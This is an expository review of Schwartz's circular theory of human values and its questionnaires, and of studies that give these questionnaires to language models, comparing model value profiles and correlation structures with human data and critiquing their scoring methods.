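# Measuring and steering the values of language models with psychological theories of human values

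## How human values are thought to be structured, and how they are measured

Psychologists have long studied which broad goals people care about and how those goals fit together. Since about 2022, researchers have applied the same theories and questionnaires to large language models. They want to know which values a model expresses when it answers questions or gives advice, and whether they can shift those values by rewording a request, altering the model's internal activity or training it further. The best-known theory in this work comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who arranged human values in a circle. Discussing whether a language model fits that circle is hard without knowing what the circle looks like in people and how well they fit it themselves.

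### What counts as a value

Psychologists define a value as a broad goal that a person considers important across many situations and uses as a guiding principle. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, list seven features that most psychological models of values share. The two that matter most for measurement are that values take effect through trade-offs with one another and that each person ranks them in a fairly lasting order of importance. Nearly everyone values safety, for example, so learning what someone would give up for it is more informative than learning that they value it. A *value profile* is a list of scores, one for each value, that shows a person's order of importance.

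An attitude is narrower than a value because it is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as immigration or a carbon tax. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not a given member cares about it. A trait is what someone is like rather than what they think is important, so an untidy person can still believe that order matters.

In an introduction for the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz describes values as deep-seated orientations that help explain people's opinions and behaviour. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) cites a study from Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued a stable society were much more likely to expect bad consequences from immigration. How much people valued their own personal safety made no difference to this expectation.

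### Schwartz's circle

Earlier psychologists mostly listed values. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon proposed six types of value in 1931, and Milton Rokeach proposed thirty-six values in 1973. Schwartz's 1992 theory added rules for how values relate to one another. He derived ten values from the universal needs to sustain the body, deal with others and keep a group alive. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same range into nineteen narrower values. The table condenses the definitions from Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021).

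| Original value | What it aims at | Values in the refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting for oneself | thought; action |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | stimulation |
| Hedonism | pleasure | hedonism |
| Achievement | success by society's standards | achievement |
| Power | control over people and resources | dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image), on the border with security |
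| Security | safety and stability, for oneself and for society | personal; societal |
| Tradition | keeping up the customs of a culture or religion | tradition; humility, on the border with benevolence and universalism |
| Conformity | not upsetting people or breaking rules | rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

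The first column lists the values in their order around the original circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. (In the 1992 version, tradition and conformity share a segment, with tradition on the outside.) One action can often serve two neighbouring values, while an action that serves a value on one side of the circle tends to frustrate a value on the other. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, someone who defies an authority acts on both self-direction and stimulation, and against conformity. Psychologists call this circular arrangement a *circumplex*.

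The circle can be summarised by two *bipolar dimensions*, which are axes with a named orientation at each end. The first runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually hedonism) to conservation (security, tradition and conformity). The second runs from self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) to self-enhancement (power and achievement). Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel the conflict between the opposite ends of each axis. The choice of axes is a convenience, since Schwartz and Cieciuch describe the same circle equally well with other pairs, such as one axis from personal to social focus and another from growth to self-protection.

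The number of values is also a matter of convenience. In 1992 Schwartz compared values to a continuum and called his own partition arbitrary. He and later colleagues have likened the continuum to the colour circle, which can be divided into as many named colours as one likes. The argument for using nineteen values is that broad ones can hide opposite tendencies. In an Italian sample, Schwartz and colleagues found that older people cared more than younger ones about protecting nature (a correlation with age of 0.26) but less about tolerance (−0.13), although both belong to universalism. The narrower values also explain opinions slightly better. When the team asked people in 15 samples whether it is hard to get ahead in life without a lot of money, six of the broad values explained 14.3% of the variation in their answers and six of the narrower ones explained 16.5%. The narrower values still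 left more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, even though the researchers had good reason to expect values to matter for this belief.

The theory is testable because it predicts how values correlate with each other. Going round the circle from any value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step, reach their lowest point somewhere near the opposite side, and rise again on the way back. The correlations between values and other variables should follow the same pattern. For instance, how religious people are correlates most positively with how much they value tradition and least positively, or most negatively, with how much they value hedonism. The correlations usually fall steadily from tradition to hedonism in both directions round the circle.

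Some researchers use the circle to calculate how similar any two values should be. If *n* values are equally spaced, two values *k* steps apart form an angle of 360*k*/*n* degrees, and the cosine of that angle can serve as their expected similarity. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), which compares the circle with directions inside language models, uses twenty values, so each step is 18 degrees. Neighbours have an expected similarity of 0.95, values a quarter-turn apart have 0, and opposites have −1. Schwartz's theory specifies only the order of the values, so equal spacing is an extra assumption, and two values opposite each other on the circle need not be the pair in sharpest conflict.

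### How well people fit it

To test whether values form the predicted circle, researchers correlate every value with every other across many respondents. They then use multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map, on which values sit closer together the more positively their scores correlate. In 2012 the team started the program from the predicted arrangement, which might have biased the result, but they got very similar maps when they started it from the data.

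The largest of these tests, by Schwartz and Cieciuch, surveyed 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, mostly using convenience samples. On the map of the pooled data, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the pooled map, using a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match, and treated scores above 0.90 as a good match. Every group passed this threshold on the first dimension. On the second, 40 groups passed, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed.

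The second dimension separates growth values from self-protective ones. Groups from more developed countries matched it better (a correlation of 0.48 with the Human Development Index). The paper suggests that prosperity gives people more freedom to pursue growth. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire works less well in poorer countries, and the correlation is consistent with both.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ a great deal in how they rank the values, but that most societies, on average, rank them in a similar order. In the 49 groups, benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked near the top, and tradition and power at the bottom. On a six-point scale, the typical group rated benevolence (caring for those close to them) about 2.2 points above power over people. A language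 model that ranks benevolence high and power low therefore matches the average of nearly every society, so this ranking does not show whose values in particular the model resembles.

In 2012, benevolence and universalism swapped places on the map in all 15 samples, contrary to the order in the table. Other researchers had seen the same swap among adolescents and attributed it to items with the word "should", but it persisted in the new questionnaire, which had hardly any such items. Schwartz and colleagues guessed that protecting nature has become a social norm, which draws it towards conformity, but said they had no definitive explanation. Schwartz and Cieciuch later reported a perfect match with the theoretical circle, but with the 2016 version, which came after this finding. Their result is good evidence that the order repeats from one large dataset to the next, and weaker evidence that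 it could be predicted in every detail from the 1992 reasoning.

How closely the data match the circle of ten values also depends on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that an analysis of 53 samples of teachers, who had filled in an older questionnaire, gave an average match of only 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the new one. The new questionnaire may be better at detecting a pattern that was always there, or the circle may depend on careful wording of the items. Schwartz is an author of both the 2012 and the 2021 tests, so work by researchers outside his group of co-authors is useful. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the new questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

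Scores from two groups can be compared only to the extent that the test works the same way in both. This property is called *measurement invariance*, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the same items go together in both groups. At the next level, metric invariance, each item is also tied equally strongly to its value in both groups. At the highest level, scalar invariance, people who hold a value equally strongly also give the same rating, whichever group they belong to. Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance for most values, with self-enhancement falling a little short, but did not find scalar invariance for any of the four broad groups of values. Researchers can therefore compare the order of values within Ghana with the order within Sweden, or compare how values correlate in each country, but they can't safely conclude from the raw averages that people in one country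 care more about power than people in the other.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

With Schwartz's first instrument, people rated 57 abstract terms, such as equality or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so he wrote the *Portrait Values Questionnaire* (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item briefly describes a person and what matters to them. One item for hedonism (roughly paraphrased) describes a woman who cares about enjoying herself, and one for conformity describes a woman who takes care not to annoy anyone. Respondents compare the person with themselves and choose one of six answers, from 1 ("not like me at all") through 3 ("a little like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). Four of the six answers deliberately express some likeness. Most people think they should find most values important, so the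 scale needs finer steps where most answers fall.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) has three main versions. The original has 40 items and covers the ten values. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version that takes two to five minutes. The newest, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Most studies that test the structure of all nineteen values in language models need a version of that length. The shorter versions are less reliable. Reliability is a coefficient that rises towards 1 as the items for one value agree more with each other. Averaged over the ten values, it is 0.57 for the 21-item version, 0.64 for the 40-item one and 0.76 for the PVQ-RR. Even in the PVQ-RR, the reliability of humility averages only 0.47.

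Researchers disagree about how many values the short version can distinguish. Schwartz reports in his repository that scaling maps separated all ten in 79% of 71 samples. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which a stricter statistical method could separate only seven, so researchers had to merge some neighbouring values. A fine distinction, such as that between tradition and conformity, is therefore doubtful when it rests on 21 items.

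Scoring takes three steps. The researcher averages the items that belong to each value. Next comes the respondent's average over every item in the questionnaire. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the *centred score*, which is positive for values the respondent puts above their own average and negative for those below it. GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences that documents survey scales, recommends this for comparing priorities and for correlating values with anything else, because people use rating scales differently. Some tick high numbers throughout and others are sparing. (It also recommends checking which way the numbers run, since in some versions 1 means "very much like me".)

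An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a questionnaire covers only four values, with the same number of items for each, and that Ana and Ben get these averages:

| Invented respondent | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ana, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
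| Ben, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

On the raw scores, Ana seems to want power much more than Ben does. After centring, they have the same profile, with power last for both. If Ana really does care more about everything, centring discards that information, which is appropriate only if one wants to know about priorities. Centring also corrects only the level of someone's answers, not their spread. A respondent who rates the four values 4, 3.67, 3.33 and 3 has the same order as Ana but a much flatter profile. A respondent who ticks 5 for every portrait gets a centred score of zero on every value.

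Centring makes some negative correlation between values unavoidable, which matters when interpreting claims that values are "opposed". When each value has the same number of items, a respondent's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. If the values also vary equally across respondents, the average correlation between them must be −1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of values. This is −0.06 for nineteen values, −0.11 for ten and −0.33 for four broad groups. This arithmetic does not determine which pairs of values correlate negatively, so that pattern can serve as evidence for the circle.

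By design, the questionnaires also don't specify a setting. Schwartz treats a person's priorities at work or in the family as variations around a general profile, and researchers can measure these variations by changing the instructions.

### Three other structures

Schwartz's theory is popular but far from the only one. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, counted 34 articles that used his model and 10 that used moral foundations. The main alternatives differ in what they measure and in whether they imply anything about conflict between values.

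Starting from surveys of IBM employees, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede described national cultures on separate bipolar dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and the degree to which people accept unequal power. Each country gets one score per dimension. The dimensions do not form a circle, so the theory gives no basis for inferring one score from another. The scores describe averages of whole societies, and applying them to a single person or chatbot is a stretch. Schwartz also has a separate theory of national cultures, in which three bipolar dimensions again form a circle of compatible and conflicting values, according to *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015).

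The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced answers to the World Values Survey, a poll repeated in many countries, to two axes: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival against self-expression values. They then mapped each country as a point on these axes. Researchers also use the map to evaluate language models. For example, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, score models on such axes before and after further training. The map is useful for showing that a respondent's answers resemble those of one region more than another, but with only two axes, it shows much less about which particular values support each other.

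Moral Foundations Theory covers moral judgement, which is narrower than values in general. People can value novelty, for example, without considering it a moral duty. The revised version has six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't arrange these in a circle or in opposing pairs. It groups care and equality as individualizing foundations and the other four as binding foundations. The theory allows a person to score high on all six. In Schwartz's theory, nobody can put every value first, and a profile that ranks both power and universalism far above everything else would look odd.

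### Language models in brief

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers usually build one in two stages. In *pre-training*, they adjust the model's internal numbers on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as a sermon or a forum argument, and can therefore reproduce the values of very different writers. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which response is better, until it follows requests as an assistant. Nearly all chatbots in public use have gone through this second stage. A difference in values between a base model and its tuned version suggests what instruction tuning changed.

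A model's *prompt* is the text it receives. This can be a single question, but it can also include the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, a character to play or a complete questionnaire. Unless a developer adds memory, each new conversation starts without any information from earlier ones. Three hundred runs of a questionnaire can therefore count as 300 respondents or as one respondent answering 300 times, and researchers have to decide which before they compute any correlation.

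Runs differ because of *sampling*: the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model gives. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. For temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives the answer "5" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%, it answers "5" in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 64% at 0.7. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run gives "5" and the runs don't show that "4" had a probability of 40%.

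In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to six models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They note that most earlier studies used one or the other. A temperature of 0 makes a study easier to repeat, but it also makes repeated runs of the same prompt nearly identical. Correlations between values need respondents who differ, so at temperature 0 the researcher has to vary the prompt to create those differences.

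## Value questionnaires given to language models

The most direct way to find out which values a model expresses is to give it a questionnaire written for people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research that does this. It lists Miotto and colleagues (2022) and Fischer and colleagues (2023) among those who drew on established value inventories. It also cites Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2024), who found that models put concern for others near the top and power near the bottom, a result that has recurred since.

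Much of the early evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later studies mostly find the same broad pattern in newer models, but they also give reasons for caution. Ye and colleagues report that models lean towards socially desirable answers, that rating scales introduce further distortions, and that changing the role in the prompt can change a model's value profile.

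### From questionnaire to score

Researchers turn each item into a prompt, usually by keeping the original wording and adding instructions. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) used the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much each person described is like them. "Like you" has no obvious meaning for a chatbot, so the answer depends partly on how the model interprets the question.

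*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) built each prompt from a setting, a value with its definition, the answer options and a required output format. It used eight versions of every question, varying the description of the setting, the wording of the value and the instruction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked each item separately, so that neither the order of the items nor earlier answers could affect the result.

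A chatbot may respond to a question about values with a balanced essay, so the prompt has to require one answer from the scale. The options can affect the result. Shen and colleagues' form runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral midpoint and a separate option for "irrelevant". Their sample prompt for models has only four options, two for agreeing and two for disagreeing, so a model that would have chosen "irrelevant" has to agree or disagree.

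Researchers can let the model write a reply and extract the number, or they can average the permitted answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If "5" has a probability of 60% and "4" has 40%, the average is 4.6. Zhang and colleagues score models from these probabilities. Some companies do not reveal them, so researchers have to estimate them by counting answers over many runs.

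Some of the probability usually goes to words that are not on the scale, such as the beginning of a refusal. Suppose "5" gets 54%, "4" gets 36% and other words get the remaining 10%. If the researcher rescales the first two to add to 100%, the average is again 4.6, and the data no longer include the refusals.

Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. Shen and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt and found less than 5% variance, but they used a temperature of 0.2, which should produce similar answers. Repetition does not measure how much an answer depends on the wording, so the team also averaged over its eight versions of the prompt.

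Refusals are hard to score. When Segerer gave models an item about success and impressing others, DeepSeek R1's response was that an AI has no personal ambitions. Gemini 2.0's response also denied any wish to impress others, but it reinterpreted success as giving useful answers and chose "a little like me", which scores 3 out of 6. A researcher can discard a response like DeepSeek's, repeat the question or count the response as "not like me at all". Discarding such responses leaves gaps in the data on the values that least fit an AI. Counting them as low ratings makes the model look uninterested in status, when the response may only mean that wanting status doesn't apply to an AI.

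The researcher then averages the items for each value and, to compare priorities, subtracts the respondent's average across all items, as with people. This corrects for a respondent's tendency to rate all items high or low. In Segerer's results, ChatGPT gave higher ratings than Gemini and DeepSeek in all four broad groups of values, so on raw scores it would seem both the most caring of the three and the most interested in power. Segerer corrected for this with a regression that included a separate term for each model's general level of agreement, which has much the same effect as subtracting the average.

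### The profile that keeps appearing

According to Ye and colleagues, language models usually score high on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security in Schwartz's questionnaires, and low on power and achievement. The results for benevolence, universalism and power match those of most human societies. It is less clear whether models also share the high priority that people give to self-direction. Many models score high on it in the data of Zhang and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues do not list it among the models' priorities.

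Segerer's comparison of ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 supports part of this summary. Across the three models, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for self-transcendence items (benevolence and universalism) as for openness items. Conservation items, which cover security, conformity and tradition, got almost the same ratings as openness items, which conflicts with the claim that models rank security and conformity near the top. ChatGPT and Gemini rated power and achievement lower than openness, but these estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

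DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two did, even allowing for its lower ratings overall. Its odds of giving a higher rating on these items were an estimated one-eighth of what they would otherwise have been. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5% to 91%, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. Segerer connects the result with collectivist values in Chinese culture, but also suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have designed it to speak more modestly about itself. DeepSeek's remark about having no ambitions fits the second explanation at least as well. With only one Chinese model, the comparison can't separate the influence of Chinese culture from one company's choices.

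Studies disagree most clearly on security. Ye and colleagues list it among the values that models favour, but Shen and colleagues found that models largely rejected "national security". This may be partly because security covers both personal and societal safety, so a model could endorse health and family safety but object to an item about protecting the nation from enemies.

### People and models in the same settings

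To compare models directly with people, Shen and colleagues had 112 people and five models rate the same 56 values from Schwartz's earlier work. The people came from seven countries, with four people per country for each of four settings: healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services. In the healthcare setting, for example, a doctor uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis.

The team reduced each rating to "agree" or "disagree" and measured how closely the models' answers matched people's with an F1 score, which is 1 when the two sets of answers are identical. DeepSeek R1 had the highest average score, at 0.529, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest, at 0.405. Every model had its lowest score for people in India, between 0.235 and 0.345, although the sample included only 16 people from each country.

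An F1 score of about 0.5 can occur even when people and models agree on more than half of the values. Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as 1, and the F1 score normally measures the match on whichever answer has that code, so it would leave out the values that both sides accept. Suppose that people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of the same ones. The F1 score is 2 × 8/(10 + 20), or 0.53, yet the two sides agree on 42 of the 56 values, or 75%. Since people accepted most values, the published scores probably overstate the disagreement.

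People and models may also have answered different questions. Participants chose which values *AI assistants* should align with in the setting described, while under the sample prompt a model supposes that it comes from a certain country and states how strongly it agrees with each value. Participants said that ambition, wealth and enjoying life were irrelevant to an AI, which they would hardly say about their own lives. Their support for national security is therefore a view about how AI should behave, but a model answering as an imaginary American may not have been giving a view about AI.

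### A survey of 106 models

In a far larger study from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. They put each question into 625 situations, which combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. They compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 people who took the same survey.

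This design requires 242 × 625 = 151,250 queries per model, which agrees with the stated figure of about 150,000. For 106 models, that is 16.0 million queries, but Zhang and colleagues report 31.8 million, almost exactly twice as many. They do not explain the difference, but a second round in which the models reasoned before answering would account for it.

The World Values Survey does not sort its questions by Schwartz's ten values, so five language models decided by majority vote which values each question relates to. For each value, a question has a weight of +1 if it counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it does neither. Adding up the weighted answers gives each model ten scores in each situation, one per value.

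The team treated each model and each country as a cloud of such profiles and measured how far apart the clouds are with the Wasserstein distance. For a single value, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, the formula is

*W*² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average of a group and σ its spread. If a model averages 0.8 with a spread of 0.05, and a country averages 0.4 with a spread of 0.15, then *W*² is 0.16 + 0.01 and the distance is about 0.41. The different averages account for 94% of the squared distance. The full version does the same for ten values at once.

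The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the country most similar to them, and differences in averages accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training has condensed human values into a narrow, idealised core that lies outside the range of human societies. The table shows some of their results.

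| Respondent | Distance from the average person | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|
| All people together | – | universalism, power, conformity |
| The most extreme of five groups of people (10.5%) | 0.691 | stimulation, power, self-direction |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | hedonism, power, benevolence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
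| GPT-4o | 0.952 | stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

In the first row, power ranks second of the ten values among people, whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch found it at the bottom in their 49 cultural groups. An error in the conversion is much more likely than Schwartz's questionnaires having mismeasured power so badly in so many places. The conversion also seems wrong in one published example, where all five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence is the obvious choice. Anyone who says that friends are very important therefore scores higher on stimulation and conformity.

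The score for power may also depend on very few questions. The changes in power that the team reports for two small models are all close to multiples of one sixth, as they would be if the score averaged two questions with four possible answers each. If so, power's rank depends heavily on which two questions were used.

The labels on the models' scores are just as doubtful. Stimulation ranks first for half of the 22 models listed individually in the paper, and benevolence is among the top three for only six. Segerer found self-transcendence clearly ahead of openness in an analysis that included GPT-4o, but in this paper GPT-4o ranks stimulation first. Achievement is among DeepSeek's top three values here, but the version of DeepSeek that Segerer tested rated it low. The conversion explains these reversals more simply than a real difference in the models' priorities would.

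Even with wrong labels, the distances could still show that models answer the survey unlike people. They do not show that models have different *priorities*, because neither of the published scoring formulas subtracts the respondent's own average. Suppose a model ranks everything as the average person does but scores 0.3 higher on all ten values. Its distance from that person is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the closed models in the study average 0.98. People differ in this way too, since one of the team's five groups, with almost a quarter of the respondents, scores low on all ten values. A gap that comes mostly from different averages is what one would expect if models simply agree more. (The formula for models also uses plus and minus signs while the one for people has none, so the formulas alone don't settle whether the team scored both alike.)

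A model also looks more unusual when compared with countries than with individuals, because averaging over thousands of people hides most of the differences between them and national averages therefore lie close together. The most extreme group of people is 0.691 from the overall average, and six of the 22 listed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, are closer to that average.

The evidence for a *narrow* core is weaker still. Only 11 of the 21 models that the team calls representative vary less than every national group. A national group's variation is between individuals, while a model's is between situations described in prompts. Each model's score is also an average over its probabilities for every possible answer, which removes some random variation that remains in the people's results because each person gives only one answer per question.

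Zhang and colleagues say that models show both "swing", meaning that answers change when one repeats a question, and "rigidity", meaning that a model keeps returning to certain positions and resists correction. They introduce both ideas with a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the emoji for a tweet, five times each at a temperature of 0.2. The answers were inconsistent on more than half of the tweets, but each model gave its most common answer more often than the correct one, by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3. This shows that models can repeat wrong guesses about emojis, which has little to do with values. The team also found that a prompt alone could shift most of the ten values in the two models it tried to change, which is hard to reconcile with rigidity.

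The team also proposes predicting whether a prompt is enough to change a given value or whether the model needs step-by-step reasoning or further training, then using the least demanding method that will work. The predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases on new data, but always predicting that a prompt is enough would have been right in 17.

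## Whether models' answers keep the human pattern of compatible and opposed values

A model can produce a human-like ranking of values fairly easily by rating whatever sounds kind highly and whatever sounds greedy low, which puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, as in almost every society. Schwartz's theory also predicts which values' ratings rise and fall together across people. This pattern is much harder to match by accident, because nineteen values form 171 pairs and a preference for nice-sounding answers doesn't explain why respondents who rate tradition highly should rate stimulation low.

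One completed questionnaire can't show whether a model's answers keep the human pattern of compatible and opposed values, because calculating correlations requires respondents who differ. Runs that differ only through random sampling don't help much, because their correlations reflect that randomness. Researchers therefore vary the prompt to simulate a population of different characters.

### Turning correlations into a map

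Multidimensional scaling, the method that psychologists use to test the circle in people, is easiest to follow with only four values. The correlations in this table are invented:

| Invented correlations | Benevolence | Stimulation | Power | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Power | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Tradition | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1 |

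Each row adds up to zero, as it must for centred scores that vary equally. The researcher turns each correlation *r* into a distance, for example with the formula √(2(1 − *r*)). Benevolence and power should be 1.90 apart, and benevolence and stimulation 1.48. A program then searches for four points on a flat surface that are these distances apart. No exact solution exists, because a square with sides of 1.48 has diagonals of 2.10, not 1.90. The closest fit is a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2.00, with benevolence opposite power and stimulation opposite tradition, as the theory predicts.

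Suppose a second population has the same average scores, but benevolence correlates at −0.8 with stimulation, and power correlates at −0.8 with tradition. The ranking is the same and the map is still a perfect square, but the values are in the wrong order around it. A round map is therefore not enough to show the human pattern, and researchers have to compare the positions of the values with those on the human map.

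Procrustes analysis compares the two maps by shifting, rotating and resizing one until it lies as close as possible to the other. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching points, and it runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for no resemblance. Some resemblance always arises by chance, so a rough calculation for nineteen randomly scattered points gives an average misfit of about 0.92 rather than 1.

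### Five ways of asking the same questions

Rozen and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2, all of which now have successors. Each model answered the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. The first, plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The second added a title and surname, and the third a random age, gender, occupation and hobby. In the fourth, the model wrote a short description of a character and then answered as that character. In the fifth, which the team calls *value anchoring*, they told the model to answer as a person committed to one value, described with a phrase from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

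The team compared the models' answers with those from Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey. To compare rankings, it used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order. Many combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.8. GPT-4 with the plain prompt was a clear exception. It ranked obeying rules first, compared with 16th for people, and caring for close others 18th, compared with first for people.

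For the correlations between values, the misfits at a temperature of 0.7 were:

| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic details | Written character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
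| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map was barely better than a random one. Rozen and colleagues attribute this to runs that hardly differed and to models' inconsistent answers to items about the same value. In an earlier version of the paper, they conclude that one can't treat a language model as an individual with coherent priorities. The inconsistent answers support that conclusion, but the lack of variation between runs does not, because nearly identical runs amount to a single respondent.

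Gemini's results at a temperature of 0 show that a model can rank values much as people do without reproducing the human pattern of compatible and opposed values. When it answered under different names, its published ranks had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, but its map had a misfit of 0.71. With value anchoring, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.79, but the misfit fell to 0.11. Comparing only the rankings would therefore favor the prompt with different names, despite its much larger misfit.

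Value anchoring did best or tied for best in five of the six models at the higher temperature. To find out why, the team lined up all the anchored answers so that the anchored value came first and the others followed in their order around the circle. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the average score was highest at the anchored value, fell gradually to a low point near the opposite side of the circle and then rose again.

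A wave of this shape is enough to produce the circle. Suppose the anchored value is at angle θ and the character's score for a value at angle φ is cos(φ − θ). If the anchors are evenly spread around the circle, the correlation between any two values is the cosine of the angle between them, so the values form a perfect circle. The wave is a real finding about the model, because the prompt mentions only one value. But the even spread comes from the researchers' choice of anchors, and prompts that use names or hobbies don't guarantee it. It is therefore notable that Gemma 2 9B came so close to the human map when given only names.

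The anchored population is also less varied than one would expect from 300 runs. The team lists only twenty anchoring phrases, one for each value and one for animal welfare, so each phrase would get 15 runs if they were divided equally. At a temperature of 0, those 15 runs would be almost the same. The fit with anchoring remained good when the team gave the Llama models one item after another instead of all 57 at once, with the misfit staying between 0.14 and 0.18.

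### Simulated populations with dominant values

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended this work to seven models and tested links between values and behaviour. They used the 40-item questionnaire and ten prompts, one for each of the original values. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values one of these, such as power, and included Schwartz's definition of that value. They ran each prompt 100 times.

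It then mixed the answers into five kinds of population. The simplest gave each of the ten values an equal share. Three others used estimates of how many people have each value as their dominant one. According to these estimates, up to 53% of people have no dominant value. One of the three populations left this group out, another divided it equally among the ten values, and the third filled it with answers the model gave without any value prompt. The fifth population gave more weight to the prompts that had produced the most human-like correlations.

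In the table, the scores for structure are 100 × (1 − misfit). Yehudai and colleagues label them correlations, but this is the formula they give. The last column shows how closely the links between values and behaviour matched those in people, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Model | Structure, equal shares | Structure, unprompted answers for 53% | Links to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 78.2 | 79.5 | 61.2 |
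| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.6 | 87.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.5 | 82.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.4 | 88.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75.7 | 80.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.8 | 84.8 | 68.0 |

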